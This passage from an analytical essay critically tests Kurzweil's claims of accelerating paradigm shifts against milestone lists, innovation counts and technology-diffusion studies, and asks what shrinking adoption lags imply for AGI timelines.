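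The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) gives the general proof. If each event is r times as old as the next, an event of age t has a gap of

t − t/r = t × (1 − 1/r),

which is always the same fraction of t. In Modis's list, leaving out the last step, each milestone is on average about 2.1 times as old as the next, so the formula gives a gap of just over half the age. Anyone who spaced events evenly along a logarithmic timeline would produce much the same chart.

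People could easily group older events more broadly than recent ones without meaning to. The post suggests that a writer in 1600 would have found as many momentous events in the previous century as we find in the twentieth, but that a modern writer sums up most of them as "the Reformation". Modis's list similarly has one Renaissance milestone for the printing press, the European discovery of the Americas and the scientific method, which together took well over a century to arrive. Grouping twentieth-century events that broadly would merge modern physics with the transistor.

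A related problem is that seven of Kurzweil's biological events are nested groups: mammals, primates, apes, great apes, the genus *Homo*, *Homo sapiens* and *Homo sapiens sapiens*. Biologists could draw up a similar series for cattle, with each narrower group appearing closer to the present. The choice of technologies is also open to dispute. *Ray Kurzweil's Exponential Mythology* (2009) objects that the chart includes personal computers but not spaceflight. Adding the 1969 Moon landing would split the interval between the computer and the personal computer in two.

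In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum, who agreed with much of Kurzweil's book, extended the chart's line from the 1970s to the previous month, which implied that major inventions should by then have been arriving about once a week. The writer Kevin Kelly argued more generally in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that someone who had drawn the chart in 1800 would have concluded that the singularity was happening then.

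In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He argued that a logarithmic axis of years before the present cannot show future dates, and that the charts were meant only to show that paradigm shifts had accelerated in the past. For projections, he referred readers to his adoption chart, which has a linear time axis.

That is a fair answer to Drum, but then the milestone charts cannot be used to date the singularity. The forecast depends instead on the adoption chart, whose ten-year doubling comes from the single step between the mobile phone and the web. The answer also does not address selective memory, which would distort a chart of the past just as much as a forecast.

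### Do fifteen lists remove the bias?

Kurzweil anticipated the complaint that he had picked events to suit his thesis. He writes that the straight line "does not depend on my particular selection of events", and supports this with a second chart that combines fifteen lists from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History, the astronomer Carl Sagan and the biochemist Paul Boyer. The points form a thicker band because the lists differ in the events they include and the dates they give, but the band follows the same line.

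Modis had collected most of these lists for his own study. His first attempt used 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, and critics objected that the choice might be biased. For *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002), he therefore gathered twelve lists from other people and added a thirteenth himself. He derived 28 clusters from their 302 dates and called the clusters canonical milestones.

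The agreement among the lists answers the charge that Kurzweil invented the pattern. Averaging them also reduces random errors, such as one author's odd date for the first stone tools, but it cannot remove an error that every author shares. Suppose each list misstates an interval by a random 30 percent or so, and a common habit of memory adds a further 50 percent to all of them. Averaging thirteen lists cuts the random error to 30/√13, or about 8 percent, but leaves the shared 50 percent unchanged.

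Nearly all the authors were writing in the late twentieth century, from similar textbooks, for readers who wanted the story to reach their own time. Sagan's list comes from a "cosmic calendar" that compresses the history of the universe into one year, with monthly divisions early on and seconds at the end. Modis noticed that Sagan sometimes seemed to choose events so that each division would have one.

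The lists also cover little of the recent past, which matters most for a forecast. The museum's list ends with Columbus, and the *Britannica*'s jumps from the arrival of modern humans 100,000 years ago to "Present". Of the twelve outside lists, only Sagan's reached the twentieth century, which is one reason Modis added his own. He acknowledged that the other lists had influenced it. The most recent milestones, from modern physics to the internet, therefore rest largely on Modis's judgment.

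Modis's way of combining the lists may have straightened the line further. He sorted the dates into periods that get longer, on a logarithmic scale, the further back they go, and he chose the periods so that each would hold one cluster. This tends to space the milestones fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, which is enough to produce a straight line.

Others who made such lists have had the same worry. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made a list in which each event is about half as far from a final date, around 2040, as the event before it. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), he then suggested that societies may give equal space in memory to periods that get twice as long with each step back in time. Important events would then always seem to come faster toward the present, which might be why there has "never been a shortage of prophets".

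Modis raised the possibility himself in a 2012 book chapter, after an acquaintance told him that Facebook was as important as the internet and belonged on his list. Modis (2025) replies in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* that people are unlikely to forget events of the highest importance, especially from the few centuries since the Renaissance. That is plausible, but forgetting is only part of the problem, because people can remember both the printing press and Columbus and still count them as one milestone.

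Lists from other centuries would be a much better check. If the events in histories written in 1700 and 1900 also clustered in the decades before publication, memory would be the likely cause. If those histories had the same long gaps in those decades that modern lists do, the acceleration would look real. None of the fifteen lists allows that comparison.

### Modis expects a slowdown

Modis does not share Kurzweil's conclusion, although they use the same data. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumes that all the milestones are equally important, so the complexity added is

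ΔC = I / ΔT,

where I is the constant importance and ΔT is the gap. A gap half as long means twice the added complexity. This "complexity" is just the gap turned upside down, so it adds no independent evidence about how complex anything became.

He fitted two curves to these values, using each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date. One was exponential, and the other was the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and then levels off. Modis preferred the logistic, which had a confidence level of 70 percent against 30 for the exponential. Each figure is the chance of seeing a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if that curve were correct, and neither is low enough to rule its curve out. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that the data could be the first half of a logistic curve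 or the approach to a singularity.

The two curves give very different forecasts. On the logistic curve, complexity was growing fastest around 1990, and the next three intervals would last 38, 45 and 69 years. On the exponential, they would last 13.4, 6.3 and 3.0 years, each about 0.47 times the one before. An endless series of intervals shrinking at that rate would total 13.4 / (1 − 0.47), or about 25 years, so infinitely many world-changing breakthroughs would have occurred between the internet milestone in 1995 and about 2020.

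An endless series of milestones plainly did not occur, even by a generous count. In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis noted that the exponential had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that "we have seen none". His judgment of the individual dates is less certain than it sounds, because someone else might have chosen the smartphone for 2008.

The logistic curve predicted a milestone in 2033, which Modis thought might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and biotechnology. He has since decided that AI was that milestone and that it arrived in 2023, ten years early. In his 2025 study, he refitted the curve to 14 milestones since the taming of fire, using some of the old lists and a new list of 25 events that ChatGPT generated and he checked and edited. The new fit puts the next milestone around 2050 to 2052, with longer gaps between milestones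 after that.

On Modis's own dates, the gap has so far shrunk from 45 years to 28, which is shorter than the 38 he forecast. The predicted slowdown has yet to appear in his data, since the refitted curve makes the next gap about as long as the last.

### What later fits found

In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024), Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto fitted a hyperbola to Modis's milestones and to a separate list of 20 turning points compiled by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. Like Toffler, they explain the acceleration by the growing number of ways to combine what already exists.

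Bellina and colleagues' fits put the singularity in 2058 ± 18 years for Modis's list and 2016 ± 3 years for Panov's. Earlier fits had given 2029 and 2027. They conclude that it is almost impossible to get a reliable date, because the date depends so heavily on the last event in the data. They repeat an example from a 1960 paper on population growth, in which Charlemagne would have predicted a singularity 300 years ahead and Napoleon one 30 years ahead.

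The calculation of the 2058 date also contains an error. Modis counted his milestones in years before 2000, but Bellina and colleagues treat them as years before 2020. This moves the discovery of DNA's structure to about 1970 and the internet milestone to 2015. Correcting this moves the predicted singularity to about 2038, still with an uncertainty of 18 years.

They also tried a version of the model that moves forward in steps, as real events do. They write that this version has no singularity. In their forecast, however, each gap is about 0.66 times the one before, so the gaps add up to a finite total, as they do on Modis's exponential. With the dates corrected, an endless series of milestones would be complete by about 2083. The model's forecast for the first milestone after the internet can be set beside the others:

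| Basis | Years after 1995 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Modis's exponential | 13 | 2008 |
| Bellina and colleagues' stepwise model, corrected | 30 | 2025 |
| Modis's logistic | 38 | 2033 |
| Modis's date for AI | 28 | 2023 |

The stepwise model comes closest, but this is only weak evidence for continued acceleration because it concerns a single event whose date Modis chose, and the model appeared after that event. The next milestone won't settle much either. The corrected stepwise model predicts it around 2045, only five to seven years before Modis's logistic does, although their predictions differ for every milestone after that.

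Fits to other historical data give different dates. *Scale relativity and fractal space-time* (2008) reports that crises in Western economic history since the Neolithic converge on 2080, give or take 30 years. *Mathematical modelling in Physics* (2025) compares formulas of this kind, in which the intervals between events shrink as a chosen date approaches, to numerology that is "amusing but groundless". That criticism is fair when applied to the dates, though harsh on the historical data.

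### Huebner's count of innovations per person

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research center, used a much longer list in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005) and found a different trend. He took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a reference book on the history of science and technology, counted the events in each year, and divided by the world's population. The resulting rate of innovation per person peaked in the nineteenth century, with the fitted curve highest in 1873, and fell through the twentieth.

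He found that the number of patents granted to US residents, per head of population, peaked later, in 1916. According to Reason (2005), it had halved by 1985 and then recovered to three-quarters of its peak by 1999.

Huebner concluded that technology was approaching an economic limit, or perhaps a limit of the human brain, and was already 85 percent of the way there. On his curve, the rate falls below three events a year per billion people in 2024, lower than the highest rate of the Dark Ages. With eight billion people, that would be fewer than 24 important events a year worldwide. This looks far too low for a list inclusive enough to count 37 events involving space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. Huebner cautioned, however, that he was not trying to predict exact dates.

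Arthur Magazine's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005) quotes a reply from the futurist John Smart, who argued that machines now do much of the innovating out of sight, for example in the computation behind a car's design. Huebner answered that an innovation that historians of technology miss is probably minor. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, quoted in *A dark age of Innovation?* (2005), preferred to track capabilities such as transport speed and the cost of computing, only some of which had grown exponentially. His approach avoids the need to define a single innovation, but it still requires someone to choose which capabilities to track.

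Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, argued that innovators had become a smaller share of the world's population. If so, dividing the number of innovations by the whole population makes innovators look less productive than they are. Huebner had partly answered this objection with American patent data, which leave out poor countries with fast-growing populations, but patent counts also depend on the law and on how often companies choose to file.

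Huebner's result is compatible with breakthroughs coming faster, because he measured innovations per person and Kurzweil's charts concern the total. Huebner reports more innovations in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth. The world's population grew 3.8-fold between 1900 and 2000, so the yearly number of innovations could have tripled while the rate per person fell.

The decline is more of a problem for Kurzweil's explanation. If each stage of technology helps build the next, each person should produce more innovations as tools improve, but in Huebner's data each person produced fewer. Population growth could account for shorter gaps without this feedback. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* had earlier proposed a constant rate of two breakthroughs per century per billion people. At that rate, the 1.6 billion people of 1900 would produce one about every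 31 years, and the 6.1 billion of 2000 one about every eight. The gaps would stop shrinking when the population stopped growing, unless something else added inventors. Huebner named artificial intelligence as one invention that might.

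## Have lags shortened when they are measured consistently?

Hannemyr's estimates of user numbers in *The Internet as Hyperbole* can be used to redraw Kurzweil's adoption chart with every technology measured from the start of public service. Dividing each estimate by the US population gives the share of Americans who used the technology. A straight line between two of these shares then gives a rough date when the share passed a quarter.

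The telephone, for example, had 19 million users in 1908, or 21 percent of the population, and 32 million in 1913, or 33 percent. On a straight line it passed 25 percent in late 1909, nearly 32 years after the first commercial switchboard opened. The same sum for the other three gives:

| Technology | Public service begins | Share before | Share after | Years to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1878 | 21% in 1908 | 33% in 1913 | 32 |
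| Radio | 1920 | 15% in 1925 | 45% in 1930 | 7 |
| Television | 1945 | 11% in 1950 | 48% in 1955 | 7 |
| Internet | 1989 | 2% in 1994 | 28% in 1999 | 9 to 10 |

The Internet's lag is shown as a range because its growth was speeding up in the late 1990s, so it probably passed a quarter slightly later than a straight line suggests. The large fall in lags comes between the telephone and radio, as it does in Hannemyr's own count to 50 million users.

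Kurzweil's chart gives a very different impression, but its dates for when each technology reached a quarter of Americans are within two years of these estimates. The difference comes from when the count starts. The next table counts from both the first working version and the start of public service. For the first working versions, it uses Alexander Graham Bell's telephone demonstration of 1876, Lodge's wireless telegraph of 1894, Kurzweil's own date of 1926 for television, and the start of the ARPANET in 1969.

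| Technology | Reached a quarter | Years from first working version | Years from public service | Kurzweil's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1910 | 34 | 32 | 35 |
| Radio | 1927 | 33 | 7 | 31 |
| Television | 1952 | 26 | 7 | 26 |
| Internet or web | 1998 | 29 to 30 | 9 to 10 | 7 |

Kurzweil's values for radio and television match lags counted from the first working version, while his value for the web is close to the lag counted from public service. This change in starting point produces most of the fall on the chart. Lags fall by about five years over nine decades if all are counted from the first working version, and show one large drop, early in the twentieth century, if all are counted from public service.

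The web was a new use for an existing network, much as broadcasting was a new use for wireless. Kurzweil could still defend dating the web separately, as a new invention of around 1990. But if the web's lag is measured from 1991, radio's should be measured from 1920, and the two lags are then equal.

Circumstances also favored the Internet over television, yet television reached a quarter of Americans sooner. American regulators stopped licensing new television stations for four years from 1948, in the middle of the period counted. In 1994 and 1995, the online services CompuServe, America Online and Prodigy connected to the Internet, bringing about eight million existing subscribers.

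### Counting from a share of homes

Researchers can avoid the argument about base years by timing how long a product takes to get from one share of homes to a larger one. The blog essay *The Illusion of Acceleration* (2024) does this with American household data from Our World in Data:

| Product | From 10% to 25% of homes | From 25% to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 6 years | 6 years |
| Television | 4 years | 5 years |
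| Personal computer | 9 years | 15 years |

The personal computer was the newest of the three and the slowest at both stages. But radio's figure for the first stage, from 10 to 25 percent of homes, looks too long. Caldwell counted only 60,000 homes with a radio in 1922, far below 1 percent, and about a quarter of homes had one by 1927. The first stage must therefore have taken less than five years and probably took about three, which makes the personal computer look even slower by comparison.

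The essay also quotes a 2013 *Harvard Business Review* article by Rita McGrath, who wrote that cellphones reached half of households in "five years or less" around 1990, whereas the telephone had taken decades. Cox and Alm's figures don't support her claim about cellphones. Their count starts in 1983, and cellphones had reached only a quarter by 1996.

Three products are enough to refute the idea that every new technology spreads faster than the last, but too few to show the average trend. *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (Van den Bulte, 2000) provides the best evidence on that trend, using a statistical study of 31 electrical household products in the United States from 1923 to 1996. It measures how long each product took to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling, the largest share of homes it would ever reach. This way, a product that only some people want, such as an electric knife,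 can still count as having finished spreading.

The study assumes that each product's share follows a logistic curve, in which ln(s/(1 − s)) rises by a constant amount q each year, where s is the share of the ceiling already reached. At 10 percent this expression equals −ln 9 and at 90 percent it equals ln 9, so the journey takes

T = 2 ln 9 / q ≈ 4.39 / q years.

A product that reached 5 percent of homes in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to spread, and one that reached 5 percent in 1980 took 6.9, so the speed of diffusion doubled in 34 years. The increase is statistically significant and is the best evidence that American households took up new products faster as the century went on.

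It is much weaker evidence for exponential acceleration. Van den Bulte reports that q rose by about 0.09 every ten years, which is a constant amount, not a constant percentage. If that continued, each doubling of speed would take twice as long as the one before. The table compares this with an exponential fall through the same two estimates and with Kurzweil's ten-year halving:

| Product reaches 5% of homes in | Speed rises by a constant amount | Time halves every 34 years | Time halves every 10 years |
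|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 13.8 years | 13.8 years | 13.8 years |
| 1980 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 2014 | 4.6 years | 3.5 years | 0.1 years |

The estimates for 1946 and 1980 rule out a ten-year halving for these products, but they can't distinguish between the other two patterns, which diverge only after the data end.

Van den Bulte then asked why diffusion had sped up. Rising purchasing power, swings in unemployment, demographic change and the changing mix of products explained almost all the differences in speed, and no trend over time remained once the model included these factors. Products with competing technical standards, such as video recorders and personal computers, appear only late in the data and spread unusually fast after reaching 5 percent of homes.

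The acceleration is still real, because people in 1980 did get new appliances into their homes sooner. But households with more money buy things sooner, so no separate law of technology is needed to explain the pattern. A defender of accelerating returns could answer that technology made households richer. That may be true, but then the speed of diffusion adds little to the evidence from income statistics. Much else also changed as incomes rose through most of the period, and 31 products are not many for separating the effect of income from the effects of those other changes.

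### From finished invention to peak sales

Diffusion studies cover the period after people start buying a product. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, measured the wait before that for 32 successful American household products, from the last patent filed before launch to the first year of substantial sales. They call this wait "incubation time", but it is not Lynn's incubation period, which ended when commercial development began. Their measure covers roughly the last part of the innovation lag and sometimes the first slow years of sales.

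The wait averaged 8.3 years. The electric knife had none, and the dishwasher had 23 years, from 1889 to 1912. The correlation between the length of the wait and the year of launch was 0.02, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The time from launch to peak sales did shorten, with a correlation of −0.61. Splitting their list of products at the Second World War shows the contrast in years:

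| Launched | Products | Average wait before substantial sales | Average time from launch to peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1908–1939 | 17 | 8.5 | 23.9 |
| 1946–1983 | 15 | 8.0 | 13.1 (11 products) |

The electronic products in the later group had some of the longest waits. The personal computer and the cellphone each took 13 years, the compact-disc player 14 and the video recorder 17. Kohli and colleagues suggest that many products have to wait for something else, as cellphones did for transmission towers. Better laboratories do little to shorten such waits.

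The fall in time to peak is less certain. The later average leaves out those same four products because their sales were still growing when the data ended in 1992. If each had taken 30 years to peak, the later group's average would be 17.6 years. The later group also includes possible fads, such as the electric knife, which peaked after two years, and the trash compactor, which peaked after three. As *The Illusion of Acceleration* points out, the electric blender took about three times as long as the electric knife to reach a third of homes, and far more homes have a blender today.

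Kohli and colleagues cite a conflicting 1992 study by Barry Bayus, a marketing scholar, who found no apparent decrease in the years between launch and peak sales. Lists of a few dozen products can easily produce different results when the intervals within each list range from two to 49 years. Young's appliance figures showed a much steeper fall than the one in the table above.

The time before competitors enter a new market has shortened more than the time buyers take to adopt a new product. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured how long the first seller of each of 46 major innovations had the market to itself. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. Truncation may exaggerate this roughly tenfold fall, but it is unlikely to explain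 all of it.

Faster entry means that other firms could copy a product, or design around its patents, sooner than before. This can make products cheaper and so help them spread, but it doesn't show whether anyone was inventing the next product sooner.

### Lags across countries

American household goods are a narrow sample. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers 15 technologies, including ships, railways, telephones, electricity and computers, in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. It defines the adoption lag as the time between a technology's invention anywhere in the world and its arrival in a given country.

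Few countries recorded when they first used each technology, so the two economists inferred the date from how its use later grew. In their model, a technology is a series of improved versions. A new version adds more to output when a country has only a few than when it has many, so use grows quickly at first and then more steadily. If growth is slowing sharply in one country and has already settled down in another, the technology probably reached the first country later. For steam and motor merchant ships, this method gives arrival dates of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so the American lag was 25 years.

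The method fails for almost a third of the combinations of country and technology, putting adoption more than ten years before the invention. Comin and Hobijn discarded those cases, along with a few imprecise ones, and kept 836. The average lag in these was 47 years, or 45 in the version published in 2010. Ships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries, while personal computers and the Internet took less than 15 years.

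On average, the lag before countries adopted a technology was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later it was invented. The decline was linear, with almost the same slope before and after 1950, so the shortening began long before digital technology. Lynn's averages happen to fall at nearly the same rate, although Lynn measured a different interval. Comin and Hobijn note that the trend "cannot go on forever".

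Truncation affects the newest technologies here too. The study required more than ten annual observations for each case, so a country that first went online in 1998 could not qualify by 2003. Excluding these late adopters lowers the Internet's average lag. But nearly every country was online by 2000, so the missing cases can't account for the difference between a century and a decade.

A more recent study takes the same approach up to 4G mobile networks. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization's 2026 report, added six technologies to the 25 that Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri had used in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*. Across 139 countries, the average lag was 51 years for the telephone, 39 for cars, 14 for personal computers and six for the Internet. The six additions show how much such figures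 still depend on what counts as an invention:

| Technology | Event counted as the invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | Silicon cell at Bell Labs, 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | General Motors prototype, 1973 | 37 |
| Wind power | First reliable multi-megawatt turbine, 1978 | 23 |
| 2G mobile networks | Launch in Finland, 1991 | 8 |
| 3G mobile networks | Public launch in Japan, 2001 | 7 |
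| 4G mobile networks | Commercial launch in Norway, 2009 | 2 |

The count for solar power starts in a laboratory and the count for electric cars with a prototype, but the counts for all three mobile networks start when customers could already use them. Kurzweil's chart has the same inconsistency, which skews the trend in the same direction. The Internet's six-year lag is likewise counted from 1983, when its present protocol came into use. Counted from the ARPANET, its average lag would be 20 years, longer than the personal computer's.

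Fink and colleagues find that lags fell by 5.7 percent for each later year of invention after 1990, compared with 0.92 percent before it. The faster rate implies a halving time of about 12 years, close to Kurzweil's ten. However, it rests entirely on the three mobile networks, each of which was an upgrade to a system that operators already ran. The data for them also count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. (The abstract gives an average lag of 15 years for technologies invented since 2000, but the only two in the results, 3G and 4G, average seven years and two.)

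Popular adoption charts can share the selection bias that may have affected Lynn's sample. Someone drawing such a chart in 2000, for example, would have had little reason to include solar power or electric cars, because hardly anyone used them. When charts leave out technologies that have not yet spread, the slow cases they show are mostly early ones.

Countries also differ in how intensively they use a technology once it arrives. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about half as intensively as advanced economies do. Among technologies invented before 1990, later inventions had shorter adoption lags but a wider gap in intensity of use.

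### Trying AI, using it and working with it

Generative AI has spread faster than the Internet did, even when both counts start at public release. About a seventh of the world's population was using AI after less than three years by Microsoft's count, while less than 1 percent was using the Internet after four years by the Commerce Department's. No reasonable change to the base years would close this gap.

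Using an AI tool once requires almost no commitment, which complicates the comparison. *The Illusion of Acceleration* explains ChatGPT's quick start with five attributes that the sociologist Everett Rogers used to account for the speed of adoption. A product spreads faster if it has a clear advantage over the alternatives, fits people's habits, is simple, is easy to try, and has benefits that other people can see. ChatGPT did well on all five. People already knew how to type into a box and wait for an answer, they needed no credit card, and the news was full of other people's experiments. A family that bought a radio in 1925 had made a larger commitment, so radio homes are better compared with regular AI users than with everyone who has tried a chatbot.

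At first, many more people tried ChatGPT than used it regularly. According to the figures UBS used, only about one in eight of its users in January 2023 visited on an average day, and many may never have come back. Unlike the electric knife, however, ChatGPT went on to gain many regular users. Its 800 million users in 2025 were counted weekly, which excludes people who tried it once and left.

A business can adopt a technology long before it gets much benefit from it. Computers are the best-documented precedent. *Did Computer Technology Diffuse Quickly?*, a study of mainframes between 1968 and 1983, found that the average machine in use was never more than six or seven years behind the best available. Slow hardware replacement therefore could not explain why computers took so long to improve their users' economic performance. The delay had to have another cause, such as the time it takes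 to write software and reorganize work. User counts for AI can't show whether businesses are getting from adoption to benefit any faster than they did with mainframes.

### How fast each interval has shortened

Converting the trends into halving times puts the studies on one scale. The conversion assumes an exponential fall, which none of them establishes, so the figures are useful for comparing speeds and not for forecasting:

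| Interval | Source | Change | Halving time in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic discovery to first sale, US | Lynn | 37 to 14 years | 32 to 37 |
| Finished invention to substantial sales, US | Kohli and colleagues | 8.5 to 8.0 years | No clear fall |
| First sale to first competitors, US | Agarwal and Gort | 33 to 3.4 years | About 23 |
| 10% to 90% of ceiling, US homes | Van den Bulte | 13.8 to 6.9 years | 34 |
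| Invention to arrival, advanced economies | Fink and colleagues | 0.68% per year of invention | 102 |
| Invention to arrival, developing economies | Fink and colleagues | 1.22% per year of invention | 57 |
| Public service to a quarter of Americans, radio to Internet | *The Internet as Hyperbole* | 7 to between 9 and 10 years | No fall |

Kurzweil's ten-year halving time is less than half the shortest in the table. Most of the well-supported shortening happens after a working product exists. Competitors enter the market sooner, new technologies reach poor countries sooner, and American households acquire appliances sooner, largely because people have more money.

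There is much less evidence that the stages closer to invention have shortened. The time between finishing a household product and achieving substantial sales barely changed, and none of the later studies here measured the incubation period, where Lynn found most of the decline.

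## Do shrinking lags tell us when AGI will arrive?

Lags have shortened most clearly in the stage after an invention works, so the trend is mainly evidence of how quickly AGI would spread once built, and only indirect evidence of when someone will build it. Most writers who cite the charts to argue that AGI is near take their dates from other sources.

### Where Kurzweil's dates come from

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that computers would match human intelligence by 2029. *The Singularity Is Near* kept that date and put the singularity in 2045. His method is clearest in the 2001 essay, where he calculates when $1,000 will buy as much computation as a human brain performs.

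For the brain, he multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. For the machines, he fits a curve to the speed and cost of twentieth-century calculators and computers. In year t, $1,000 buys

10^(6 × 3.4^((t − 1900)/100) − 11)

calculations per second. This curve passes 2 × 10¹⁶ late in 2023, and no adoption time or innovation lag enters the calculation.

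Kurzweil notes that even a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing capacity would move the date only a little. On the curve, an estimate a thousand times lower moves the date to 2014, and one a thousand times higher moves it to 2032. The date depends much more on the curve, which requires computing per dollar to be doubling every 11 months by 2023.

By the figures in Kurzweil's sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), $1,000 bought somewhat more than 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2023, roughly a hundredth of what the essay's curve implied. But he had also cut his estimate of the brain's speed to 10¹⁴, so $1,000 of hardware still matched a brain more or less on schedule.

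The date of 2045 has a similar basis. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, his estimate for all human brains combined. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, it would add 10³⁵ calculations per second each year, a billion times the human total. He called that the singularity, though the calculation would support a threshold of a thousand or a trillion just as well.

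In the essay, Kurzweil calls hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and expects the software to come mainly from scanning the brain and copying its design, with microscopic robots doing the scanning by about 2030. Today's leading models came instead from training neural networks on enormous amounts of text. Kurzweil anticipated some of this, expecting computers to learn to read by the 2010s and then to work through the world's literature.

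The adoption and milestone charts support his general thesis that technology accelerates, but neither date depends on them. In the 2024 book, he uses the spread of electricity, radio, television and computers mainly as evidence that living standards have risen.

### The charts in other hands

Tim Urban's essay *The AI Revolution* (2015), on the blog Wait But Why, probably introduced more people to the argument than Kurzweil's books did. Urban imagines bringing someone from 1750 to the present, where the shock might kill them. To shock someone as badly in 1750, that person would have to bring back someone from about 12,000 BC. The story is a milestone chart in narrative form and has the same weakness, because Urban decides which changes would be shocking. But his dates for AGI come from computing costs and a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of AGI by 2040. He uses the story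 to persuade readers not to dismiss those dates as absurd.

*Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating — Because It Actually Is* (2016), written by Alison Berman and Jason Dorrier for Singularity Hub, relies more on acceleration. It uses Kurzweil's ten-year doubling to argue that very powerful technologies may be closer than people expect, and most of that argument depends on the doubling.

In *The Future Is Faster Than You Think* (2020), Peter Diamandis and Steven Kotler repeat Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years of progress in a century, and compare it to going from the birth of agriculture to the birth of the internet twice. Their main argument is that separate technologies, such as AI, sensors and batteries, are combining to transform whole industries. That argument doesn't depend on the 20,000-year figure, which is more an illustration of the book's theme than evidence for it.

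### From fast adoption to fast discovery

A technology can spread rapidly without rapid discovery behind it. The science underlying ChatGPT barely changed while it was gaining its first users. OpenAI built it from a model that had finished training in early 2022, and outside developers had been paying to use closely related models for months. The November 2022 release mostly added training for conversation, a simple web page and free access.

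Adoption can still speed up later discovery by funding it. This second feedback loop in Kurzweil's essay has been strong in AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Some of that money buys computers and researchers for the next model. But this argument depends on how much the companies earn and invest and how much progress the investment produces, and a chart of years to 50 million users is a poor proxy for any of these.

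### How much depends on the doubling time

Suppose that adoption speed did measure technical progress. A forecaster would still need to know how fast progress was doubling and how much of it AGI required. If AGI needs P years of progress at the starting rate, and the rate doubles every H years, the wait is

H × log₂(1 + P × ln 2 / H).

Kurzweil's round figure for H is 10 years, while his adoption chart as a whole implies about 43. The waits, in years, are:

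| Progress required (P) | Doubling every 10 years | Doubling every 43 years | No acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16 | 24 | 30 |
| 100 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| 500 | 52 | 137 | 500 |

A century of progress takes about 30 years at Kurzweil's pace and about 60 at the chart's long-run pace. If AGI would arrive in 2029 with the rate of progress doubling every ten years from 2001, it would arrive in about 2055 with the rate doubling every 43 years.

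The left-hand column is the bigger problem. We can't learn from the history of the telephone or the television whether AGI needed 30 more years of progress in 2001 or 500. Kurzweil tried to supply that figure with his brain estimate, so his dates depend on that estimate and not on the lags.

### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the forecast in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that faster hardware would not be enough, because human-level software would require a deep scientific understanding of human thought. Such understanding tends to get harder to extend, because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more special cases and new theories they need. They called this the "complexity brake". They expected people to still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity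 was near.

The disagreement is easy to state in terms of the model in Kurzweil's essay. He assumes that computing power is proportional to W, the stock of knowledge about building computers, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. Then

dW/dt = kW,

and knowledge grows exponentially. A brake would make each addition harder as knowledge accumulates. If growth were proportional only to the square root of W, for example, knowledge would eventually grow as the square of time, which is far slower than any exponential.

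Kurzweil's second version of the model adds exponentially growing spending, which makes the unbraked growth faster than exponential. Spending also changes the braked case. If it grows as e^(gt), the equation becomes

dW/dt = k × e^(gt) × √W,

and W ends up growing roughly as e^(2gt), an exponential again. Rapid progress is therefore compatible with a brake, as long as someone keeps paying more to overcome it.

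In *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011), Kurzweil replied that Allen had exaggerated the complexity of the brain. The genome that specifies the brain's initial design compresses to about 50 million bytes, and he attributed roughly half of those to the brain. The brain then builds its detail through repeated structures and learning. He also pointed out that software had improved quickly. Over 15 years, computers had become 43 million times faster at solving one industrial planning problem, with better algorithms accounting for a factor of 43,000.

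Neither side foresaw the route that AI took. Allen and Greaves were right that working out how the brain thinks would be slow, and nobody has built human-level software by copying a brain. But researchers built very capable systems without that understanding. Todd reports that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. These results make the end-of-century forecast look very pessimistic.

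Kurzweil was right about learning and algorithms but largely wrong about copying the brain. AI's progress may still slow, because it has depended on very large increases in spending that cannot continue forever.

### Measuring AI directly

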